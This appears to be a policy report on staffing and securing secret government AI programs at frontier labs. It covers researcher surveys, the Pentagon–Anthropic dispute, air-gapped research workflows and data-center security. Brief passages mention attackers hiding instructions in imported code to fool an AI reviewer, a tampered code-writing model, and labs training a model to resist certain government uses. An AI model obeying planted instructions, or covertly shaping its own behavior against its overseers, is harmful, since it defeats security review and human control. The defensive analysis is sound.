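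A larger survey also found that researchers' views depended on how the military would use the work. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, 17% of those they contacted in autumn 2019. Of these, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. According to ExecutiveGov's summary of a RAND survey of 1,178 software engineers in 2020 and 2021, at least a third of respondents at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI.

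In the 2019 survey, 84% of researchers thought that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. Most would therefore have objected to classifying algorithmic insights, but few to locking up model weights. People who choose to work at today's more secretive labs presumably mind secrecy less.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large survey, though its 4,260 respondents answered in the summer of 2024. They supported government funding for AI in health and education much more than for military AI, and most wanted advanced models to be open source. Two thirds thought the creators of AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. Researchers who believe this will want to know how others use their work, but need-to-know rules would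 often keep them from finding out. However, 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organizations, and only a quarter of those who named a country worked in the United States, so the survey is a weak guide to opinion at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Evidence on personal monitoring is the most limited. The closest comes from Aiken and colleagues, who asked respondents to select the downsides of defense work that mattered to them. Clearance and classification requirements bothered only one of the 17 people who disliked defense work in general, and a larger share of those who liked it. This makes sense because people who would never work for the Pentagon have no reason to worry about its clearance requirements. It also means that the people a secret program could hope to recruit are more likely to be bothered by them.

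### From Project Maven to the Anthropic dispute

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to analyze drone footage with AI, and Google won an 18-month contract to work on it. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the project in 2018, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reported that Google's exit set back the Pentagon's work on military AI. Other contractors, including Palantir, continued work on Maven.

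Google removed the pledge from its website in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. That July, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

Anthropic was willing to have a military client, but not to allow every use. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded terms that permitted any lawful use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government labeled it a supply chain risk, which shuts its products out of defense work. In August a California judge called the label unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and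 baseless’*), but in September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case about a different rule (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Staff at rival labs took Anthropic's side. Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter calling for limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that more than 30 employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic in a court filing.

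AI companies signed agreements with the Pentagon despite their employees' objections. OpenAI announced its deal on the day of the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic. At least one senior employee resigned, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. In April, Google agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. An open letter against the deal had close to 600 signatures when the news leaked and about 1,000 soon afterwards, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that eight companies had agreements covering AI on classified networks by May 1.

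Some people did leave Google, including Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer there. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported Liguori's resignation in October. The BBC spoke to several others who had left DeepMind or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). The known departures fall far short of the 31% of researchers who told Zhang and colleagues in 2019 that they would resign, or threaten to, if their organization worked on lethal autonomous weapons. But threatening to resign is easier than resigning. The comparison is also inexact because Google's contract says that its AI should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, although Google cannot enforce this.

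Employees have less leverage than they had in 2018. A former Google employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers, and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organize. Compartments would make organizing harder still, since staff could not circulate a letter about work that most of their colleagues were not allowed to know about. But secrecy would also give them more to object to. A DeepMind researcher complained to Nolan that Google had made its deal "in the dark" and that colleagues feared uses they could not see or verify. An unhappy employee in a secret program would have no way to protest openly, and might quit quietly or leak.

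All these protests concerned what the military would do with the models, so they are weak evidence of how the same people would react to a clearance, or to compartments meant only to stop China from stealing their work. Turner (2026), in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, says he told Google's leaders that he had no problem with the company working for lawful administrations of either party. He wrote a 25-page proposal for contracts that would have allowed missile defense and logistics but ruled out autonomous targeting without human control.

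Other researchers reject any military client. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) urge researchers to refuse military money even for basic research, though a majority of CSET's respondents said they would be more willing to take part if the research was basic. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia argue that the "basic" label makes scientists feel innocent while still drawing them into military aims. They suggest that researchers who can't avoid the money look for ways to sabotage those aims collectively. A secret program would be safer if anyone inclined to follow that advice refused to join.

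### Mission, tools and pay

When CSET asked respondents to give, in their own words, the best reason to work on a Defense Department project, about 65% mentioned doing good, most often for their country, and 40% mentioned the research itself and its funding. When they chose from a list, interesting problems ranked first and access to unique resources second.

Private labs now have most of the unique resources in AI. A physicist in 1943 could find the best equipment and colleagues in her field at Los Alamos, but an AI researcher in 2026 already has them at work. The government could change this by keeping the most capable models inside the program and requiring a clearance to work with them. For an ambitious researcher, access to those models might outweigh a good deal of inconvenience.

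The government can't match AI companies' pay. The main federal pay scale stops at $197,200 in 2026, while OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal. But the scale doesn't apply to contractors, so a secret unit inside a company could keep paying company salaries.

Stock is a harder problem. Its value depends on sales, so a program that took the best models off the market would reduce the value of stock held by the people it needed most. Anthropic's stock offering could also make some of its employees rich enough to refuse any work they dislike, so the program would have to attract them with its mission.

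### Would a crisis change their minds?

A crisis did change scientists' minds in the Second World War. Many of the physicists who built the atomic bomb were used to publishing freely and had never worked for an army. They joined largely because they feared Germany would get the bomb first, and several of the most important had fled Hitler or his allies.

Even so, the scientists bargained over terms. When the Army wanted to make the Los Alamos scientists officers, Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher warned the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, that good physicists would not come on those terms. Bacher accepted a post on the condition that his acceptance letter would become his resignation the day the laboratory turned military. The laboratory stayed civilian. Rabi preferred to work on radar and served only as an adviser. Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain nuclear fission, refused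 to have anything to do with a bomb.

Few people left the Manhattan Project once they had joined. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat quit in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb, and historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave Los Alamos for reasons of conscience. Nearly everyone else kept working after Germany surrendered in May 1945, although the danger that had brought them there was gone. That July, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving the country a public chance to surrender. They sent it through official channels, and President Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

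In early 1950, Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, declined to work on the hydrogen bomb. He changed his mind and joined the project after the Korean War broke out that summer.

A confrontation with China over AI probably would not have the same effect. Many of the wartime refugees were working against a government that had driven them out, whereas many of today's researchers would be working against the country where their parents live. Researchers have also been less worried than the public about the rivalry. In the 2019 survey, they rated the importance of managing risks from US–China competition at 1.77 out of 3, compared with 2.52 for the American public.

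In CSET's survey, 40% of those who already liked defense work said a greater foreign threat would make them more willing to do it, but only 9% of those who disliked it said the same. A crisis might therefore mostly motivate people who were already willing. The American public seems easier to persuade. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 39% supported developing AI weapons, and 53% did if another country was building them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

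A distant war is evidently not enough to make AI researchers accept secrecy, since the protests at Google continued after the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026. Turner cites the bombing of an Iranian girls' school as an example of how little a lab may learn about the use of its models, because Anthropic's chief executive did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in it.

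Researchers could also be alarmed by AI itself. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research, according to the think tank IFP. These employees are worried, but they want countries to cooperate, which is close to the opposite of a secret national race. They might accept strict secrecy more readily if its purpose were to keep a dangerous model out of everyone's hands.

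### How much a minority could stop

Turner thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that a few people who were hard to replace might stop the deal. He focused on Dean, who signed the court filing but is still at Google. The New York Times reported that the filing added to some officials' doubts about Google, which had already walked away from Maven and might do so again. Google still signed, about two months after OpenAI.

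AI agents make it easier to do without the ordinary engineers. If 200 of a lab's 1,000 researchers refused to join a secret program, the other 800 would each have to produce 25% more to replace the lost output. Agents could plausibly do much of that extra work, since they already finish many research tasks unaided. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan similarly said that automation was making internal resistance harder as companies needed fewer people.

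For now, this makes the few people with the best ideas more important. IFP finds strong evidence that models are getting better at research engineering, but less clear evidence about research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. A program that lost a dozen people with excellent taste could have plenty of agents and still waste them on poor experiments.

That leverage may not last. OpenAI has a 2028 target for an automated researcher, and IFP cites a simple forecast by the evaluator METR that more than 99% of AI research tasks will be automated by 2032. Refusal by key staff could badly delay a program that started in 2026, but might hardly affect one that started after full automation. Objectors who moved to a rival could also use agents to speed up the rival's work.

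The people who shape a model's behavior have another kind of influence, because they can train the model to act on their objections. The appeals court sided with the Pentagon partly because it thought officials reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work. Google's contract addresses this risk by requiring the company to help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. A secret program that relied on a lab's models for its research would need similar help from the people who train them, or its own copy of the weights and staff who could retrain the model.

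## Research without an internet connection

A researcher who has a clearance and accepts its restrictions still has to work on a computer that cannot reach the internet, the source of most of her software and data. How much this slows her depends on how complete the isolation is and how quickly other people can bring in what she needs.

### Three degrees of isolation

The mildest form of isolation is a filtered connection, in which a gateway between the protected network and the internet lets through only approved traffic. A researcher can still install an approved package in seconds and may be able to work from home. *So you think you can airgap? (No.)* (Edher, 2026) describes how Anthropic protects its weights this way because a true air gap is impractical for remote research. The method relies on a cap on outgoing data, which can stop a theft of weights without stopping most work.

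A one-way link, or data diode, is typically an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If it points inward, software can come in but nobody can use the link to take data out. However, most software relies on replies. The receiving computer normally confirms each piece of a file as it arrives, and the sender resends anything that was lost. Across a diode the sender gets no confirmation, so it has to transmit extra copies or error-correcting data. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, faced a related problem when they set out to copy customers' packaged programs automatically between two networks over an unreliable channel.

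RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes Level 5 sites built around diodes and concludes that they can be built today with proven technology. However, these sites would only run finished models. Their software is fixed, which RAND accepts as a limit on their general use, but this would not suit researchers, who change their software all day.

With a full air gap, which the SL5 Standard requires, people carry everything across on discs or drives.

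| | Filtered connection | One-way link pointing inward | Full air gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New software | Researchers download it from approved sites | Staff screen it and send it through the link | Staff screen it and carry it in |
| Results and logs | They leave through the gateway | They need a second link or a disc | Staff review them and carry them out |
| Outside AI services | Available if the lab approves them | Unavailable, since no question can go out | Unavailable |
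| Main weakness | A flaw in the gateway exposes the network | Incoming files may be malicious | Incoming files may be malicious, and so may the people carrying them |

All three arrangements have to let files in. Sonatype's *An Air Gap Doesn’t Remove the Supply Chain* argues that isolation controls how files enter a network but not what they contain. This is correct, although Sonatype has an interest in saying it because it sells tools for checking software.

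### What an AI lab brings in

Programmers build software from packages of code that other people have written and shared, and most packages depend on further packages. No frontier lab publishes a full list of the packages it uses, but figures from the national laboratories give some idea. LBANN, a Lawrence Livermore program for training neural networks on supercomputers, draws on 71 packages with 188 dependencies, according to a tutorial for Spack, the laboratory's tool for installing scientific software. Gamblin (2023), in *Overcoming Challenges to Continuous Integration in HPC*, breaks down the packages behind ARES, a Livermore physics code. Even at this nuclear weapons laboratory, 72 of the program's 116 packages (62%) came from outside. The laboratory wrote 31 of the others for its own use and 13 as open source.

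AI software is particularly risky to import because its developers built it quickly and it has many dependencies. In January 2024 alone, according to RAND, researchers disclosed four critical flaws in MLflow, a tool for tracking experiments, and a flaw that let one program read data another had left in a graphics chip's memory.

AI chips need drivers, which let the operating system control them, and firmware, the code that runs on the chip itself. RAND noted a high rate of serious flaws in the drivers. Under the SL5 Standard, the chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. This stops a hacker from installing a doctored version, but the lab has to wait for the manufacturer to fix any firmware flaw.

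Training data is the largest import, but it is easy to carry. A few large drives could hold 60 terabytes of text, for example, which is 10 trillion words at six bytes a word. Reading it all would take more than 300,000 people a full working year, so the lab has to rely on automated screening, which Thiergart and colleagues consider inadequate against the best attackers. Sabotage is therefore harder to prevent than theft, because a lab can keep its outgoing data small but has to bring in an enormous amount of unread material to train a model.

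Most organizations that disconnect from the internet lose access to the best AI models. A frontier lab can run its own models on its isolated network, so its researchers would keep their agents. But the agents would lose live web search and would have to work from a saved copy of the web that gets older every day.

Some imports are easy to overlook, such as an evaluation tool that uses another company's model to grade answers, or a package that contacts its developer's server during installation. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, an essay for chief information security officers, recommends preparations that take little effort, such as logging which web domains staff use. A lab could also block every outgoing connection on a test copy of its systems and see what breaks. *Air-Gapped AI*, by VIDIZMO, which sells air-gapped systems, predicts that most functions will keep working, some will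 need a manual process, and a few will stop working.

### One urgent update

Suppose that on a Monday somebody discloses a flaw in a library that reads image files. A malicious image could take over any machine that opens it, and the lab is about to train a model on a billion images. An engineer at an ordinary company could install the corrected version in under a minute. On a network that follows the SL5 Standard, the update would go through roughly six steps:

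1. **Collection.** An engineer downloads the new version and its dependencies to a connected machine that holds no secrets, and checks the publisher's digital signature.
2. **Scanning.** Software in a separate staging area looks for malicious code. It also looks for content meant to mislead AI models, because an attacker could hide instructions in the code to fool an AI reviewer.
3. **Review.** A person examines whatever the scanner flagged and, for code that will run near the weights, probably every changed line.
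4. **Transfer.** Someone copies the approved files to a disc and carries it across, and a machine on the other side scans them again.
5. **Signing.** Engineers build the library from its source code, test it and sign it, since the enclave refuses unsigned software.
6. **Installation.** The engineers pause any job that uses the library, replace the old version and restart.

The work might take a day or two, but each step can involve a queue. One informal estimate is that a new library takes three to four weeks to reach a classified site because people have to review and transfer it by hand. No classified site appears to have published measured times. The nearest figure comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where Spack cut the time to deploy ARES on a new machine from weeks to a few days. That figure covers installation, not security review, but it suggests that better tools can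 remove some of the delay without weakening security.

Queues also depend on staffing. If each of 1,000 researchers asked for one new package a month, reviewers would receive about 50 requests per working day. At two hours each, these would occupy 13 full-time reviewers, which a frontier lab could easily afford. If AI agents made ten times as many requests, the lab would need about 125 reviewers, or would have to let AI do most of the reviewing and accept that attackers will try to fool it.

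Slow updates matter less on an isolated network in one respect, because an attacker on the internet cannot reach the flawed library directly. Isolation helps less with the image library, because the lab itself would carry in the malicious image. Slow updates also leave the network running old software with publicly known flaws, which makes it easier for anyone who gets in to move around.

### Copying open-source code or replacing it

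A lab can vet open-source packages and keep its own copies, or it can write replacements.

A mirror is a collection of copied software packages that an isolated cluster can install from. In Spack's *Tutorial setup*, an engineer gathers the source code on a connected machine and copies it to the isolated cluster, where the installer checks the mirror before trying the internet. *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (2019), a plan for secure research computing, lets researchers install software from the internet as usual in its two least sensitive tiers. In stricter tiers they use mirrors, and code that no mirror holds, such as a researcher's own GitHub project, has to be brought in another way. AI labs would often need to bring in code this way, because new methods tend to appear first as GitHub projects.

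A mirror can also protect a lab by being slightly out of date. In late December 2022, attackers replaced one component of the test version of PyTorch, a popular tool for training models, with a malicious package that copied sensitive data from the machines that installed it. The package was available for about five days. A mirror that waited two weeks before accepting new versions would not have copied it, but the same rule would also delay fixes for known flaws by two weeks. A sensible lab would make exceptions for urgent fixes, and attackers would then try to make malicious updates look urgent.

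RAND's Level 5 rules out most outside software. Thiergart and colleagues are less strict, calling for custom versions of critical components where suppliers pose an unacceptable risk. They want the lab to keep the source code and tests for these versions so that it can maintain them.

Critics of rewriting point out that thousands of companies run the popular packages every day and report the flaws they find. A tool that only one lab uses doesn't get this testing, so more of its flaws stay hidden until an attacker looks for them. Hiring many engineers to write replacements also gives more people the chance to plant a flaw.

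This is a good objection to replacing all the software, but a weaker one to replacing a small core. The flaws in popular AI tools show that heavy use does not make software safe. A replacement can also be much shorter than the original, because the lab needs only the functions it uses, and leaving out the other code also leaves out any flaws in it.

AI has made rewriting software far less work. In 2026 engineers used AI agents to rewrite programs of several hundred thousand lines in days or months, often with one person directing most of the work. Agents can also search the new code for flaws continuously, which partly makes up for the missing users who would otherwise find them. But a state that obtained the code could run the same search, and it would need to find only one flaw that the lab's models had missed. If one model writes the code and a similar model reviews it, they may also share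 blind spots. If someone had tampered with the model that writes the code, every program it produced would be suspect.

Agents also help with mirrors. *LLMs as Packagers of HPC Software* (2025) tested a Livermore system that writes the instructions Spack needs to install a program. Across 308 software projects, the share that installed rose from 19.7% with a single unaided attempt to nearly 83% when the system could use examples and repair its mistakes. People would still have to fix about 50, and a program that installs correctly may not be safe.

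AI tools can also be wrong about which software exists. In Sonatype's *When AI Writes Code, Who Governs the Dependencies?*, 27.8% of 36,780 upgrades suggested by leading coding tools pointed to unusable versions, including some that did not exist. Models don't learn about packages released after their training ends. A lab on an isolated network can fix the problem fairly easily by giving its agents an exact list of what its mirror contains.

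For most labs the best division would probably be to rewrite the small amount of software that touches the weights and mirror the rest.

### Repairs by outsiders

Large clusters break down often. When Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Meta attributed 78% of these interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 37 hardware interruptions a day, though newer chips may be more or less reliable.

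Few of these faults need someone on site immediately. Meta's software handled all but three of the interruptions without significant manual work, mostly by restarting the job. Someone still has to replace the broken parts eventually. In a rented data center, that is usually a technician from the data center's owner or the equipment manufacturer.

Under the SL5 Standard, a visiting technician needs a constant escort from the highest vetting tier, and the lab logs everything the technician does. A small team could do the escorting. If 12 of the 37 daily faults needed a two-hour repair, and two vetted people attended each one, the escorts would work 48 hours a day in total, which is six people on eight-hour shifts.

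Unusual faults are a harder problem. The people who understand a chip best work for its manufacturer, and they usually diagnose faults from logs and memory dumps that customers send them. A memory dump may contain part of the model's weights, and even a log can show how a lab spreads its model across chips. If uncleared engineers cannot take such files away, the lab can get some of the manufacturer's engineers cleared, or it can remove the sensitive parts of the files, which may also remove information needed for the diagnosis. It can also try to reproduce the fault on a machine that holds no secrets. Lawrence Livermore has an unclassified supercomputer, Tuolumne, with the same design as its much larger classified one, El Capitan. A similar smaller machine would help an AI lab, but some faults appear only at full scale.

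Manufacturers like to get failed parts back so they can learn what went wrong, but a secure site will destroy any part it cannot be sure is free of secrets. The manufacturer then learns less about the defect, and the next repair may take longer.

Attackers can exploit a site that struggles to get repairs. RAND warns that they might deliberately break a critical service, expecting staff to connect an outside debugging device in their hurry to fix it.

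### How often air gaps leak

Networks meant to be isolated sometimes connect to the internet without their owners knowing. Many Secret and Top Secret networks run automatic tests to check whether they can reach it. A single unnamed expert told RAND that unintended communication happened on such networks about 300 times a year, though it is unclear whether this figure covers one network or many. These incidents were not necessarily thefts, since a brief accidental connection is useful only to an attacker who is ready for it. But even experienced operators have to keep looking for connections that should not exist.

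Deliberate attacks are better documented. According to RAND, the security company ESET identified 17 families of malware that had used USB devices to get into isolated networks over 15 years, all suspected to be the work of states. Almost half exploited a software flaw to run automatically when someone plugged in the drive. Almost half let the attackers send commands in as well as get data out, and many operated for years before anyone noticed. The true number is presumably higher, because ESET could count only the ones somebody had caught.

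Malware can reach networks that have no internet connection, as two of the best-known cases show. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's isolated uranium enrichment plant, spread on USB drives and used at least four previously unknown software flaws. In 2008 an infected flash drive in a military laptop in the Middle East spread malicious code to US classified networks. The Pentagon did not publicly confirm the breach until 2010.

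Researchers have also made isolated computers transmit data without a drive, using the small internal speaker to send ultrasound and the memory wiring to produce a Wi-Fi signal. These methods require malicious software to be on the machine already, and they tend to be slow. At 20 bits a second, copying a 2-terabyte model would take about 25,000 years. But a 256-bit encryption key would take 13 seconds, and a kilobyte describing a training method would take less than seven minutes.

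An air gap still has value, because an attacker who has to get a drive into a guarded building faces more expense and risk than one who can work from a desk abroad. But the record suggests that most of the danger lies in the files and devices that people carry in. For this reason, a talk at the Southern California Linux Expo (2026) proposed clearing houses where staff control every transfer instead of assuming that the gap will protect them.

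### Testing an air gap on researchers

Setting up an isolated site can be quick. Spectro Cloud's *Classified AI factory from loading dock to live in record time* reports that one contractor had a working set of AI chips in an air-gapped classified data center within 30 days. Spectro Cloud sells the software involved and does not name the customer. The example covers only setup time, and a lab also needs to know how much research its staff can do at the site afterwards.

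The SL5 Task Force is building prototype data centers with frontier labs, according to its page at MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. The projects it offers trainees include setting up air gaps and measuring how productive researchers are behind them. Neither the task force nor Anthropic has published any measurements.

The effect of an air gap on research would be difficult to test well with people. Researchers who know that a trial lasts two weeks can download what they need beforehand or put off awkward tasks until it ends, which would make the air gap seem less disruptive than it is. A trial could also overstate the disruption, because staff would not have had time to build a good mirror or learn new habits.

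AI agents would be easier to test. A lab could give an agent the same hundred research tasks twice, once with the internet and once with only a mirror and a saved copy of the web, then compare how many it finished and how long it took. The test would not measure the effect on conversations between colleagues, but it would cover a growing share of the work. It would also show which missing packages and websites caused failures, so the lab could add them before it needed the air gap.

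Labs would benefit from doing this early. Thiergart and colleagues want a lab to be able to switch to Security Level 5 within six months of deciding to. If each new library takes three to four weeks, a team could get through only about seven rounds of finding a missing package and waiting for it in those six months.

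## Securing hyperscale data centers

An air-gapped site can be small if it is only for testing how researchers work, but one for training a frontier model is enormous. No publicly known classified computing facility is close to that size.

### A classified supercomputer and a frontier campus

El Capitan, the classified machine at Lawrence Livermore, was the world's fastest supercomputer when it appeared in late 2024. LLNL's *Reference Systems* lists 44,544 accelerators, the chips that do most of its computing, and Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) puts its power use at 30 megawatts.

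The National Security Agency's data center in Utah is a better guide to construction, because the government built it as a SCIF from the start. According to Data Center Knowledge, only a tenth of its million square feet was for computers, and the rest was offices and support space.

OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, is one of seven sites in the Stargate project. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that each of the campus's eight buildings holds 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, so a single building has more AI chips than the El Capitan supercomputer.

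| | El Capitan | Utah Data Center | Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 30 megawatts | 30 megawatts at first, with room for 35 more | 824 megawatts for computing, about 1,200 in total |
| Size | 87 cabinets | 1 million square feet | About 4 million square feet |
| AI chips | 44,544 | Secret | About 400,000 |
| Owner | Energy Department | National Security Agency | Oracle owns the computers, and Crusoe developed the site |
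| Main user | The laboratory | Intelligence agencies | OpenAI |
| Construction workforce | No new building | 5,000 to 10,000 jobs forecast | About 7,000 people a day |

Colossus 2 in Memphis is larger than the Abilene site. In late November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through permits and satellite images, estimated the Memphis site's computing power at 1,246 megawatts, about 40 times El Capitan's. Three weeks earlier, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had listed 946 megawatts. The difference alone would run ten El Capitans. About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so measurement error could explain the change between the two estimates, but not the fortyfold gap with El Capitan.

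The frontier sites also involve more companies than Livermore, where the owner is also the customer. Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus* describes an original plan for Oracle to lease the site and sublease it to Microsoft for OpenAI's use. Anthropic trains on computers owned by Amazon and by Anthropic's competitor SpaceXAI. If the government classified the work at such a site, each company whose staff entered the protected area would need a facility clearance.

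### Walls, guards and builders

The SL5 Standard's chapter on buildings, *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, calls the protected area a Red Zone. The barrier around it has to stay unbroken wherever a pipe, duct or cable passes through. This is routine for a conference room with one air vent, but computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. The Abilene site has to carry more than 800 megawatts of heat out through the barrier, and engineers must seal the opening for every cooling pipe against sound, radio signals and intruders.

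The amount of shielding a data center needs grows with its number of racks. Blackwell chips commonly come 72 to a rack, so Abilene would have about 5,600 racks of them. If the SL5 Standard keeps its provisional requirement for 100 decibels of extra shielding, each of those racks would need a shielded enclosure that still lets coolant, power and data in. Operators could instead shield whole halls, but then one badly fitted door would expose thousands of chips.

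Guards are easier to scale. The standard expects someone to respond to an alarm within five minutes where sensitive material is outside locked containers. That presumably includes running servers, so the guards have to be on site. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so even 60 posts would need about 300 guards. At $150,000 each, they would cost about $45 million a year, which is small compared with the tens of billions of dollars a gigawatt site costs.

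Some physical weaknesses are also cheap to fix. Harris and Harris toured a large data center with former special forces operators, who thought an attack costing less than $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility. The site's security lead estimated that repairs would take six months to a year. One operator thought simple additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack. Harris and Harris withheld the method, so outsiders can't check the operators' estimate, but long waits for replacement equipment make the repair time plausible.

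Vetting the builders would be much harder. According to W.Media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*, about 7,000 electricians and other tradespeople came to the Abilene site every day. Sponsoring them all for Top Secret clearances would nearly double DCSA's February 2026 queue of contractor cases, and anyone who left for another job would have to be replaced by someone with a clearance.

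Unvetted builders can undermine a building's security. In the 1980s, American inspectors found that Soviet workers had put listening devices in the concrete of the new US embassy in Moscow. The United States removed the top floors and had cleared Americans rebuild them, and the embassy opened in 2000, two decades after construction began. A data center in Texas would not use a hostile state's workforce, so a reasonable compromise is to vet the people who build the Red Zone and inspect everyone else's work. That could still mean vetting thousands of people, because computers and their cooling take up most of the floor area at an AI site.

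### Security inside the building

Ordinary data center security standards mostly cover the connection to the outside. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used standards, including several from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with the design of a training cluster. The think tank found that most of a cluster's traffic never leaves the building and that the links between AI chips have no point where security equipment could inspect the traffic.

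The volume of traffic inside AI server racks makes it difficult to inspect. VentureBeat reports that the links inside one Nvidia Blackwell rack can carry 130 terabytes a second, and those in the newer Rubin racks can carry 260. A 2-terabyte model could cross the Blackwell links in about 15 milliseconds. Rubin can encrypt traffic across the whole rack, which stops someone who taps a cable from reading it but also hides it from the lab's own monitors.

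Another gap is checkpoints, the saved copies of a partly trained model that let a training run resume after a fault. A lab that saved one every hour for 90 days would make 2,160 copies of its most valuable file. It would delete most of them, but a thief needs only one, and a saboteur could alter one and wait for the lab to restart from it.

The management network may be the most important part of a data center to secure. Operators use it to restart servers, install firmware and check temperatures, so someone who controls it can reach much of the cluster at once. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends isolating it and treating it as one of the site's most sensitive systems.

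It proposes adding AI-specific rules to NIST's existing catalogue instead of writing a new one. The SL5 Standard already does much of this, and in July 2026 NIST published its own draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. The Foundation for American Innovation kept its analysis manageable by assuming that one company owns and uses the whole site. But at Abilene, Oracle's staff might control the management network while OpenAI owns the model, so a standard would also have to define each company's responsibilities.

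### What a lab can add later

Some of these measures can wait until a lab decides it needs them, but others must be part of the data center's design before construction begins. The first two lead times below are rough judgments, and the others draw on interviews by Harris and Harris and on the SL5 Standard.

| Measure | Latest time to start | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, fences, barriers | After opening | Weeks to months |
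| Isolated management network, locked-down checkpoint storage | After opening, with some interruption | Months |
| RAND's Level 4 as a whole | After opening, for most measures | At least 18 to 24 months |
| Continuous enclosure and emissions shielding | Before construction | The time to build a new site |
| Domestic sources for critical parts | Before ordering equipment | Years |
| Security features in AI chips | Before the chip's design is final | Years |

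Shielding should be planned before construction because it affects where pipes run, how far ducts are from the computers and how much empty ground surrounds the building. Harris and Harris think operators probably can't retrofit existing sites to the necessary standard, and one expert they consulted thought moving from Level 4 to Level 5 would almost certainly require new buildings. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* makes a slightly weaker claim, that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only way.

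The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A secure one started in December 2026 might open in late 2028, but this optimistically assumes that shielding and vetting add no delay.

By then the largest data centers will be bigger. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and two more years at that rate would make it about 11 times larger. Growth may slow, because the largest site that Epoch AI tracks for 2028, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, would have less than twice the power of Colossus 2. Better chips would have to provide the rest of the 11-fold increase. But builders have already started on that site and on most of the others due in 2028, so the buildings used to train that year's models will be unsuitable for classified work unless their owners planned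 for shielding from the start.

A lab could limit the damage by designing one building on a new campus to the higher standard. A building like those at Abilene would draw about 100 megawatts for computing. It could not train the largest models, but it could store them once trained and support experiments on them.

### Parts from abroad

A secure building still contains equipment made elsewhere. Harris and Harris are most worried about baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server's temperature, power and memory and keep working when the server is off. They report that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of them. Most transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts, and investigators have found hidden electronics in some Chinese transformers.

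AI chips also cross borders during production. In 2025 Harris and Harris calculated that the Arizona factory of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, could produce the equivalent of 11.5 million Nvidia H100s a year if it made nothing else, several times as many as a 5-gigawatt site could power. But nearly all the packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, took place in Taiwan. A processor made in Arizona could therefore cross the Pacific twice, and a spy at the packaging plant would have a chance to tamper with it. TSMC has announced packaging plants in Arizona, which would make that trip unnecessary.

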